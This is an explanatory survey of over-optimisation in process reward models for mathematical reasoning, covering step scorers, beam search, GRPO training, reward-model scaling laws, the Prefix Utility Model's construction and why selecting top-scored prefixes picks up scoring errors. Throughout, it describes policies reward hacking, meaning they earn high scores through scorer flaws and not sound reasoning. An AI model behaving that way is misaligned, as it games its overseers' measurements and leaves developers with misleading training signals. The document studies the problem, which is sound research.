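# Over-optimisation of learned prefix scores: reward hacking in process-level rewards for reasoning

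## What it means to score unfinished reasoning, and to over-optimise the score

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning in steps before they give an answer. A second model can rate that reasoning while it is still unfinished. Developers use the ratings to choose which of several partial solutions to continue, and as a reward for training the first model. Because the ratings are only estimates, a procedure that optimises strongly for them can produce highly rated text whose reasoning is bad. Past that point, further optimisation stops improving the answers or makes them worse, which is called over-optimisation. Most of what researchers know about over-optimisation at the level of single steps comes from mathematics problems and from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the findings may not apply to other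 subjects or to the largest commercial systems.

### Steps, prefixes and scorers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a short algebra problem to show how people label reasoning. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. In a typical solution, the numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7. Setting x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14.

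The policy is the language model that writes these lines. Each line is a step, and a prefix is everything up to the end of some step. A scorer is any learned model that gives a number to a prefix or a finished solution. An answer checker is an ordinary program that compares the final answer with 14. Nobody trains it, so it has no learned errors for a search to find. But as Lightman and colleagues point out, it also accepts solutions that reach 14 through faulty reasoning.

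An outcome reward model rates only finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained one by sampling many solutions, running the answer checker on them, and having the model predict the result. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step, usually for correctness, given the problem and the steps before it. A PRM is still a learned model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that this kind of verifier brings back, at the level of steps, the vulnerability to gaming that answer checkers had removed.

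A PRM produces one score per step, so comparing whole solutions requires an aggregation rule that combines the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the minimum. Thirty steps at 0.98 each have a product of about 0.55 but a minimum of 0.98, so multiplying can give a long solution a low score even when every step scores highly.

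Large-scale step labelling began with PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly gave them solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, and retrained the PRM between rounds to correct its mistakes. Choosing from up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, the final PRM picked a correct one on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Its lead over the outcome model widened as the number of samples grew. The researchers kept the policy fixed rather than training it against the PRM, so the result supports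 using the PRM to choose solutions but doesn't show how it would perform as a reward.

A step score can measure correctness or continuation value, which is the probability that a given solver reaches the correct answer from a prefix. Suppose the policy solves the fraction problem 60 times in 100 without a prefix, and 90 times in 100 once the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) is in place. The prefix then has a continuation value of 0.90. Its gain, the continuation value minus the same solver's success rate without the prefix, is 0.30. The line "if x = 1, the denominator is −4" is true but has little or no gain. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide PRM labels into these two kinds and note that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer. The Prefix Utility Model (PUM) of Zhou, Cao and Ye (June 2026) is of the second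 kind, since they train it to rank prefixes by gain.

### How search uses the scores

Say the policy has written x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and samples three ways to go on. The numbers below are invented.

| Next line | Score of the prefix | Continuation value | Likely answer | Score once finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.90 |
| B: 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.40 |
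| C: write the fraction as 2k/5k, so 5k = 6k − 7 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 14 | 0.85 |

Branch B doubles the 3x but not the 7. Branch C is sound (k = 7, so the numerator is 14) but unusual, and its equation looks just like B's with a different letter. A scorer that has learned what correct lines tend to look like could easily rank B above C, as it does here.

Best-of-N means sampling N finished solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Of these three, it keeps A. The early misjudgement of B doesn't affect the choice, because the scorer has more evidence once the solution is finished, and 7/14 is plainly not 2/5.

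Step-level beam search extends several prefixes and keeps only the highest-scored ones after each step. With room for one prefix, it keeps B and discards A and C, the two viable prefixes, from which a correct solution can still be reached. With room for two, it keeps B and A. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies the method to writing software tests, keeps three. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that once a search has pruned every prefix that leads to a correct solution, no later computation can recover that solution. Pruning is safe only with a check that never rejects a viable prefix, and learned scorers generally offer no such guarantee. Hariri, Chen and colleagues add that, for pruning, ranking the competing prefixes correctly often matters more than the overall accuracy of the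 scores.

Monte Carlo tree search is more forgiving. It visits branches repeatedly, evaluates what it finds there (with a learned score, or by writing solutions out to the end), and averages the results back up the tree. A standard rule, UCT, goes next to the branch with the largest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where Q is the branch's average so far, n the number of visits to the parent, n_a the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant. Suppose that after ten visits B has had six with an average of 0.40, A three with 0.70, and C one with 0.60. With c = 0.5 the rule gives B 0.71, A 1.14 and C 1.36, so the search returns to C, which it has barely explored. One bad early score therefore need not finish a branch off. If the averages come from a learned scorer, though, a branch that the scorer consistently overrates will go on attracting visits.

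### How training uses them

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy generates solutions, a scorer or an answer checker supplies a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded text more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to the same question, 64 in that work, and scores each one. GRPO normalises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution gets the same credit. With a PRM, each token gets the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it.

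The appeal of step scores is clearest on hard questions. If every sampled solution fails, an answer checker gives them all the same reward and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the update has no signal to learn from. A PRM can still distinguish a solution that went wrong on its last line from one that went wrong on its first.

### Proxy and true objective

In each of these procedures, the score is a measurable proxy for the true objective, which is sound reasoning that ends in the right answer. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score through a flaw in the scorer instead of through better reasoning. Branch B does this by accident, but a policy can learn during training to do it regularly. Over-optimisation means optimising a learned score so far that true performance levels off or falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how a run can appear healthy to a developer because the training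 reward keeps climbing, even as separate evaluations peak and then decline.

Developers had often run into over-optimisation before 2022, but measuring it carefully takes an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general written instructions, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

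It rose and then fell. To plot the curves Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimised, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original policy. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, and R for the gold score relative to the starting policy, these formulas fitted:

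$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then extended the experiment to N = 60,000. The formula's prediction held, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

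Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same rise in gold score, and the same fall, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They look far more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

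Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths not found in that data. Random error in the proxy would not be enough to cause the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rises.

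This explanation suggests keeping the policy near its starting point, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a penalty on KL divergence as the standard way to do so. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *DeepSeekMath* also tries retraining the reward model on the policy's newest output. Another precaution is a conservative objective, which lowers each score in proportion to its uncertainty, so an uncertain 0.85 can rank below a well-supported 0.80.

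More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. As they raised the number of training comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score grew in line with √(ln M), which increases only about 1.4-fold over that range. With the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse.

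Both studies scored finished responses. Gao and colleagues listed beam search among the forms of optimisation they had not tried.

### What changes when the text is unfinished

Best-of-N makes one choice per problem. A beam search that keeps three prefixes and tries four continuations of each compares twelve candidates at almost every step. Over ten steps, it scores more than a hundred prefixes and makes ten rounds of cuts, so an overrated prefix has more chances to be kept than in best-of-N.

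The scores also affect which text the scorer rates next. Once branch B has displaced the others, every later candidate contains the faulty equation, so the search can only compare ways of finishing a flawed solution. Hariri and colleagues describe the solutions from such a search as draws from a new distribution that depends on both the scorer and the policy. A scorer that did well on the policy's ordinary output may do worse on these solutions, and training shifts the distribution further because the policy itself changes. Consistent with this, the survey by Liu and colleagues finds that PRMs are often better than outcome models for selection and search, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking. The survey attributes this to noisy step scores, which may result from too few step labels.

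Better labels are hard to get because the truth about a prefix is rarely observable. An answer checker cannot evaluate 5x = 6x − 7 until somebody finishes the solution. One can have the policy finish it many times and count the successes, but eight attempts from a prefix whose true continuation value is 0.5 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.18, and the method only works where the answer is already known. Human labels don't require a known answer, but they take a lot of work. *ScalePRM* (2025) gives the example of PRM800K, which used 800,000 judgements to cover 12,000 problems.

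Judges also disagree. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation* checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for question answering with a search tool, reports agreement on step labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The lower figure is rough, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but it concerns the kind of text that a prefix scorer has to rate. Gao and colleagues could track the gold score along their whole curves because their gold model could rate any response. Prefixes usually have no such reference, and a bad score may be noticed only when the final answer turns out wrong.

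## How a prefix-utility score is learned and where its errors come from

Developers cannot directly observe the true quality of an unfinished solution, so they train a scorer on something they can measure. They have tried three targets: whether each step is correct, the continuation value of the prefix, and its gain. A correctness score can rank two prefixes quite differently from a continuation-value score, but gain and continuation value rank prefixes of the same problem in almost the same order.

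### Correctness, continuation value and gain

Here are two ways to begin the fraction problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5:

- "If the numerator is 1, the denominator is 3 − 7 = −4."
- "Write the fraction as 2k/5k. This gives 5k ="

The −4 line from the previous section is correct but unhelpful. The 2k/5k line stops in the middle of an equation, so a labeller who marks completed steps has nothing to mark correct, but a solver continuing from it only has to write 6k − 7 on the right-hand side and solve. A scorer trained on correctness should therefore score the −4 line higher than the 2k/5k line, while one trained on continuation value or gain should do the reverse.

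People can label correctness directly, as they did for PRM800K, but the work is slow. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model writes eight continuations from the end of each step, and an answer checker grades them. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their scorers on the hard labels, which fit a standard language-modelling pipeline.

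A hard label depends on the continuation value q rather than directly on whether the step is correct. With eight continuations, the label is 1 ("correct") with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. Branch B in the earlier example, which failed to double the 7, had a continuation value of 0.05, so it would be labelled "correct" about 34% of the time. A sound step on a problem so hard that the solver finishes it only 5% of the time has the same chance, so it would usually be labelled "wrong". Sixteen continuations would raise both figures to 56%, making the label more accurate for the sound step but less accurate for branch B.

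For this reason Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success, and argue that sampled labels mix the two. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) separates them by training on separate labels for each step's correctness, supplied by a large language model, and for the partial solution's chance of success.

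Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, make continuation value the explicit target. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) outputs a number Q that a logistic function converts into a probability of success. They imagine an ideal solver that is much likelier to take a correct next step than a wrong one after a correct prefix, and likelier to finish correctly from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. From this they derive an order for the steps of a solution:

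$$Q_{\text{last wrong}} < \dots < Q_{\text{first wrong}} \ll Q_{\text{start}} < Q_{\text{first correct}} < \dots < Q_{\text{last correct}}.$$

PQM learns to reproduce this order, with an extra margin between correct and wrong steps. In one of Li and Li's examples, a solution drops a minus sign at its fourth step. PQM's estimated probability of success falls from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while the score from a model trained to classify steps one at a time falls only from 0.85 to 0.63.

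Li and Li trained PQM on Math-Shepherd's step labels, inferring the order of continuation values from their theorem rather than measuring the values. As a check, they had a 70-billion-parameter model write 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. Its success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and it moved in the predicted directions. This supports the order on average, but the order doesn't hold for every step, because the derivation treats all correct next steps as equally promising. For example, it would rank the −4 line above the start of the problem, although the line contributes nothing. The labels add another error because Math-Shepherd's data marks every step after the first mistake as wrong without checking it. PQM was better at choosing solutions when its loss ignored the order among those steps.

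Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, subtract what the solver could have done anyway. If q_s(x, p) is the probability that solver s answers problem x correctly after prefix p, and ∅ stands for no prefix, the gain is

$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\varnothing).$$

If a solver gets a problem right 95% of the time, even an opening line that contributes nothing has a continuation value of about 0.95, but its gain is about zero.

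### How PUM is built

Training the Prefix Utility Model (PUM) starts with problems from the MATH training set. Seven open models from five organisations, with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, wrote 20,000 solutions to them. Zhou and colleagues included weak models for their varied mistakes and stronger ones for better reasoning. For models that reason at length before answering, the researchers kept only the solution that follows the reasoning.

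Zhou and colleagues then paired solutions to the same problem. In half of the pairs, one model wrote both solutions and only one reaches the right answer, while in the rest, two different models wrote them. They cut each solution at 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, so a prefix can end mid-step, as the 2k/5k line does.

Six small models, called students, measure how useful each prefix is. They are Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, InternLM2.5-1.8B-Chat, Gemma-E2B, SmolLM3-3B and Phi-4-mini. Each student writes eight continuations of the prefix and makes eight attempts at the problem without it. The answer checker grades all of them, and the student's estimated gain is its solve rate with the prefix minus its solve rate without it.

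Some students' gains vary more than others', so Zhou and colleagues put them on a common scale before averaging. For student s, let μ_s and σ_s be the mean and standard deviation of its gains over all the training prefixes. With M students, the utility of a prefix is

$$G(x,p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\frac{g_s(x,p)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

PUM learns from comparisons between prefixes, not from G itself. Vertical pairs compare prefixes cut at neighbouring points in one solution, so PUM can learn whether the latest stretch of reasoning helped. Horizontal pairs compare prefixes from different solutions to the same problem whose lengths differ by at most 5%. Without that limit, PUM could do well on horizontal pairs by scoring longer text higher. Vertical pairs lack this protection because one prefix always contains the other and is therefore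 longer.

For each pair, Zhou and colleagues average the students' differences in normalised gain and compare the result with a margin. The margin is either a threshold taken from the spread of differences across all candidate pairs or a floor proportional to 0.125/n, whichever is larger. The 0.125 is how much one continuation in eight changes a solve rate, and n is the number of students with usable estimates. If the average difference exceeds the margin, they prefer the prefix with the higher utility. Otherwise they call the pair a tie, or discard it if too many students disagree about the direction of the difference. They discarded 3.7% of candidate pairs.

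This conflict filter misses some disagreements between students because it applies only to near-ties. If two students favour one prefix by 1.5 each and four favour the other by 0.4 each, the average is (3.0 − 1.6)/6 = 0.23 in favour of the first prefix. This exceeds a margin of 0.2, so the first prefix wins without the filter being applied, even though four of the six students favour the second.

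The result is 280,000 labelled pairs. PUM itself is a language model of 4 billion parameters with an added output layer that gives a single score U. For prefixes a and b, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the difference in scores into a probability that a is better:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_a-U_b)}}.$$

The training loss is −t ln P − (1 − t) ln(1 − P), where t is 1 if a won, 0 if b won and 0.5 for a tie. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together.

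Zhou and colleagues count 6.72 million continuations for PUM, from 20,000 solutions, seven prefixes per solution and 48 continuations per prefix. Their list of cut points has only six entries, which would give 5.76 million. Assuming ten steps per solution, they estimate that Math-Shepherd needed 35.6 million continuations and 18.5 times as much labelling computation as PUM. PUM needs less labelling computation because it covers far fewer solutions and uses smaller models to label them, although it uses six times as many continuations per prefix as Math-Shepherd.

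### One pair worked through

Suppose the −4 line and the 2k/5k line form a horizontal pair. The numbers below are invented.

| Student | Solved with no prefix | Solved after −4 line | Solved after 2k/5k line | Gain of −4 line | Gain of 2k/5k line | σ_s | Difference in gain ÷ σ_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
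| 3 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

If student 2's mean gain over all training prefixes is 0.05, its normalised gains are (0 − 0.05)/0.25 = −0.2 for the −4 line and (0.375 − 0.05)/0.25 = 1.3 for the 2k/5k line. The difference is 1.5, the value in the last column. Across the six students the differences average 5.0/6, or 0.83, which is well above a margin of 0.2, so the 2k/5k line wins.

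Suppose that PUM, early in its training, gives the 2k/5k line a score of 0.1 and the −4 line a score of 0.5. The model's probability that the 2k/5k line is better is then 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Training raises the 2k/5k line's score relative to the −4 line's, and once it leads by 0.4, the loss has fallen to 0.51.

Student 6 does slightly worse with the 2k/5k line. It may be a strong solver that makes more errors when the notation is unusual, or the difference may be chance, since it is only one continuation.

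### Why the baseline cancels

The last column of the table doesn't need the "no prefix" column. For student 2, subtracting the two solve rates directly gives (5/8 − 2/8)/0.25, which is also 1.5. The same holds for any two prefixes i and j of one problem:

$$G(p_i)-G(p_j)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_s\frac{\left[q_s(p_i)-q_s(\varnothing)-\mu_s\right]-\left[q_s(p_j)-q_s(\varnothing)-\mu_s\right]}{\sigma_s}$$

$$=\sum_s w_s\left[q_s(p_i)-q_s(p_j)\right],\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{M\sigma_s}.$$

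The no-prefix solve rate appears with opposite signs, so it cancels, as does μ_s. PUM therefore learns to order prefixes by a weighted average of the students' continuation values. The weights needn't add up to 1, but rescaling them doesn't change the order. The derivation assumes that both prefixes use the same students and no-prefix estimates, as they do in PUM's construction.

Subtracting the baseline matters only through the weights. Each σ_s is the spread of a student's gains, which differs from the spread of its raw continuation values. Without the baseline, PUM could therefore weight the students somewhat differently and reverse some close comparisons.

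Zhou and colleagues present gain as a way to separate a prefix's usefulness from the problem's difficulty and the solver's ability. Gain does this for a single prefix, but PUM's training only compares prefixes within one problem, where difficulty and ability are already fixed, so comparing continuation values would control for them equally well. The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score on a problem would leave the loss unchanged. A PUM score of zero therefore doesn't mean zero gain, and a positive score doesn't mean that the prefix helped.

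This means that any advantage of PUM over PQM must come almost entirely from something other than the difference between gain and value. Zhou and colleagues trained both scorers on the same pool of solutions and describe the comparison as isolating gain from value, but the scorers also differ in other ways that could plausibly explain an advantage. PUM's labels come from measured solve rates, whereas Li and Li inferred PQM's order from correctness labels. PUM also averages over several solvers, and its horizontal pairs compare different solutions, as a search must, whereas Li and Li's loss compares steps only within one solution.

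Hariri and colleagues point out that if a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it, the best possible score for a prefix is its continuation value under the policy that will write the completion. PUM's target departs from this ideal mainly because six models other than that policy write the completions.

A baseline makes a difference when the scorer learns each label separately. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides a prefix's estimated continuation value by the solver's no-prefix solve rate and caps the result at 1. It does this for steps shortly before the point at which every continuation fails. With a no-prefix rate of 0.60, a prefix with a value of 0.90 gets a label of 1, and one with a value of 0.05 gets 0.08. Any prefix whose estimated value is at least the no-prefix rate gets a label of 1, however hard the problem is.

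Giving each branch its own baseline can also change how branches rank. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the newest step changes the chance of success. Suppose one branch has just fallen from 0.55 to 0.50 and another has risen from 0.25 to 0.45. The first ranks higher on continuation value, as it would on PUM's training target, but the second ranks higher on progress (+0.20 against −0.05). Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of this progress to the continuation value, so that a search can keep a branch that has just improved. PUM comes closer to this idea in reinforcement learning, where Zhou and colleagues reward the difference between its scores for successive prefixes.

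### Noise from eight samples

Suppose a student truly solves a problem half the time after either of two prefixes. With eight continuations from each, the standard error of the difference between its two solve rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}=0.25.$$

One student's estimates for two equally useful prefixes can therefore easily differ by two continuations in eight. Averaging over six students, with equal weights and independent samples, divides the error by √6, to about 0.10. If one prefix really is better by 0.10, the averaged estimates will still put the pair in the wrong order about one time in six. Halving the error would take four times as many continuations.

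In the worked example, the 2k/5k line leads by 0.83 in normalised units, a little over twice the standard error of that lead, so the label is probably right. The margin turns many closer comparisons into ties, but its floor doesn't guarantee reliable labels, because the floor depends on the effect of a single continuation, which is much smaller than the sampling error.

Errors in different pairs aren't independent, because PUM uses the same 48 continuations every time a prefix appears in a pair. If the students do well by chance after one prefix, that prefix is overrated relative to its neighbours in the same solution and to prefixes from other solutions. Training on many problems can average out these chance errors if they are unrelated to the prefix's wording, but not mistakes that all the students tend to make on the same kind of text.

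On a very hard problem, all six students may fail every time from both prefixes. The pair is then a tie, even if a stronger model could easily solve the problem from one of them, and PUM learns to score the two prefixes equally. Very easy problems also produce ties, because the students succeed every time from both a good prefix and a useless one.

### The label depends on who finishes the solution

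Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels sampled with seven solvers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters against the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The sampled labels matched the human ones only 61 to 67% of the time. Larger solvers were no better. Labels from the largest matched the human labels on 63% of steps, and those from a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters matched on 67%. Wrong steps get good labels when the solver later corrects the mistake, and correct steps get bad labels when the solver makes a later mistake.

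When a stronger solver continues a solution, it makes fewer mistakes of its own but more often corrects mistakes already there. Ding and colleagues found this pattern in 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench, in which people had marked the first wrong step. Labels that placed the first error too early clustered on problems the solver rarely got right, while those that placed it too late clustered, for a capable solver, on problems it usually got right. Xie and colleagues used another language model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step being scored, and counted those as failures. For one 7-billion-parameter solver, this raised agreement with people from 61% to as much as 71%.

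Wang and colleagues had reported a more encouraging 86% agreement between sampled labels and their own hand labels for 160 steps. The steps came from grade-school word problems in the GSM8K training set, which are much easier than PRM800K's problems, and the solver had trained on an expanded version of the same set. They found that labels were noticeably worse when the solver hadn't seen the questions in training. They got the 86% using four continuations per step, and accuracy fell when they used more, which they attribute to false positives.

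Some of this disagreement comes from different targets rather than from error. Zhang and colleagues trained one scorer on sampled labels for 860,000 solutions, another on a language model's judgements of the same solutions, and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples. The scorer trained on human labels was best at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, with an F1 score (which balances performance on faulty and correct solutions) of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the model's judgements and 40.1 for sampled labels. The order reversed when the scorers chose the best of eight finished solutions, with accuracies of 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for the judgements and 65.9% for sampled labels. These differences are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers did better than any of the scorers, at 66.2%. Still, the reversal would be expected if sampled labels reflect the chance of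 a right answer more, and the soundness of the reasoning less, than the other labels do.

PUM's score should include a student's recovery from a wrong step, but the policy might not recover from the same step. Branch B, for example, leads to a numerator of 7 and the fraction 7/14. A student that checks its answers would see that 7/14 isn't 2/5 and go back, so the branch would have a high continuation value for that student. A policy that never checks would answer 7.

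Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over many prefixes, gain follows the same pattern for most students. It rises with prefix length on solutions that end correctly, while on solutions that end wrongly it stays near zero at first and falls sharply later. For individual prefixes, the students agree only moderately, and less when their solve rates are very different. A prefix that spells out a simple decomposition may help a weak student but not a strong one, while a terse prefix that skips steps may help only the strong one. PUM's average discards this disagreement, which could otherwise serve as a sign of uncertainty.

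The choice of students affects which policies PUM helps most. Zhou and colleagues trained one version that gave most weight to the weaker students and another that favoured the stronger ones. The weak-weighted version chose better solutions for a policy with 8 billion parameters, while the strong-weighted version chose better ones for a policy with 32 billion. Standard PUM also helped the larger policy, and its accuracy rose as it had more solutions to choose from. Scores from small students can therefore transfer to a policy about 16 times their average size, but these experiments don't show that they would transfer to the much larger commercial models.

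Setlur and colleagues find that a solver weaker than the policy can still be informative. They argue that a solver can't separate good steps from bad if it almost always fails, or if it succeeds whatever the step was. For instance, if the policy just restates the question, a very strong solver is as likely to succeed afterwards as before. A solver is useful when its success depends on whether the policy's steps are right.

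### Text unlike the training data

Even perfect labels would cover only the prefixes in the training set. PUM's longest training prefixes stop at 90% of a solution and leave out the final answer, so that PUM can't infer correctness from the answer alone. In best-of-N, however, Zhou and colleagues use PUM to score complete solutions, including the final answer and other closing text that its training prefixes never contained.

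PUM also chooses among finished solutions at the end of a beam search, and in one of Zhou and colleagues' examples it chose a solution with a wrong final answer. The problem asks for the tangent to a curve at the point (1, e/2). The solution finds the right slope and correctly writes y − e/2 = (e/4)(x − 1), but then simplifies this to y = (e/4)x + 3e/4, when the last term should be e/4. Everything before that line deserves a high score. A single example can't show that the missing answers caused the wrong choice, and across the best-of-N tests PUM had the best or nearly the best accuracy of the scorers compared. But the final line has a large effect on other scorers, as Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often give their lowest step score to the line with the final answer.

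The cut points are also artificial, because Zhou and colleagues chose them as fractions of a finished solution, and the final length isn't known during a search. In their beam search, each round adds at most 256 tokens and ends at a sentence or paragraph break where possible. They say PUM works well at cut positions it wasn't trained on, and it did outperform the other scorers in that search.

Changing the policy also changes the text that the scorer has to judge. Wang and colleagues found that their scorer beat one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this partly to their training solutions being more like the ones the scorer had to rank, since PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4. They also had about four times as much data. They later used their scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Before that training, the scorer chose correct solutions to MATH problems 37.3% of the time, compared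 with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the scorer was right 41.1% of the time and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original scorer was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

Search makes the mismatch worse because it selects text that PUM scores highly, while PUM's training solutions are ordinary samples from seven models that were not selected by PUM's scores. Unlike PRM800K, PUM's data has no rounds of labelling aimed at the scorer's mistakes, so the prefixes that PUM overrates most appear in it only by chance.

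## How choosing the highest-scored prefix selects for scoring errors

Even a scorer whose errors average zero will usually overrate the prefix that a search keeps. Suppose five prefixes are equally likely to lead to the right answer, and the scorer rates each one slightly too high or too low at random. The search keeps the prefix with the highest score, which is the one the scorer overrated most. With more candidates, the largest overrating tends to grow. Whether the search then keeps worse prefixes depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

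### Why the winner's score is too high

Write the score of prefix i as its true quality plus an error that averages zero:

$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to explain a failure of Q-learning, a method that estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value among the next available actions. Overestimated actions are more likely than underestimated ones to have the highest estimate, so the maximum is too high on average even though the individual estimates are not. For n actions of equal value, with errors spread evenly between −b and b, they proved that the average excess is b(n − 1)/(n + 1). That is a third of b for two actions, two thirds for five, and 0.88 of b for sixteen.

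Overestimation is largest when the actions have equal true values, and it disappears when one action is so much better that no error could change the order. Overestimates can also build up when each one enters the next update, which doesn't happen in a single selection. In some of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, this made the learned values often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

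Later work on language models usually assumes normally distributed errors, which have no fixed limit. Let M be the largest of m independent errors with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, the quantity e^{tM} is one of the m terms e^{tε}, so it can't exceed their sum. Taking averages, and using the fact that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, gives

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tM}\right] \le m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

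The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln m). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this bound and notes that the true average of the largest error approaches it as m grows. For small pools, the bound is well above the true average. With 15 errors, the bound is 2.33σ and the true average is 1.74σ.

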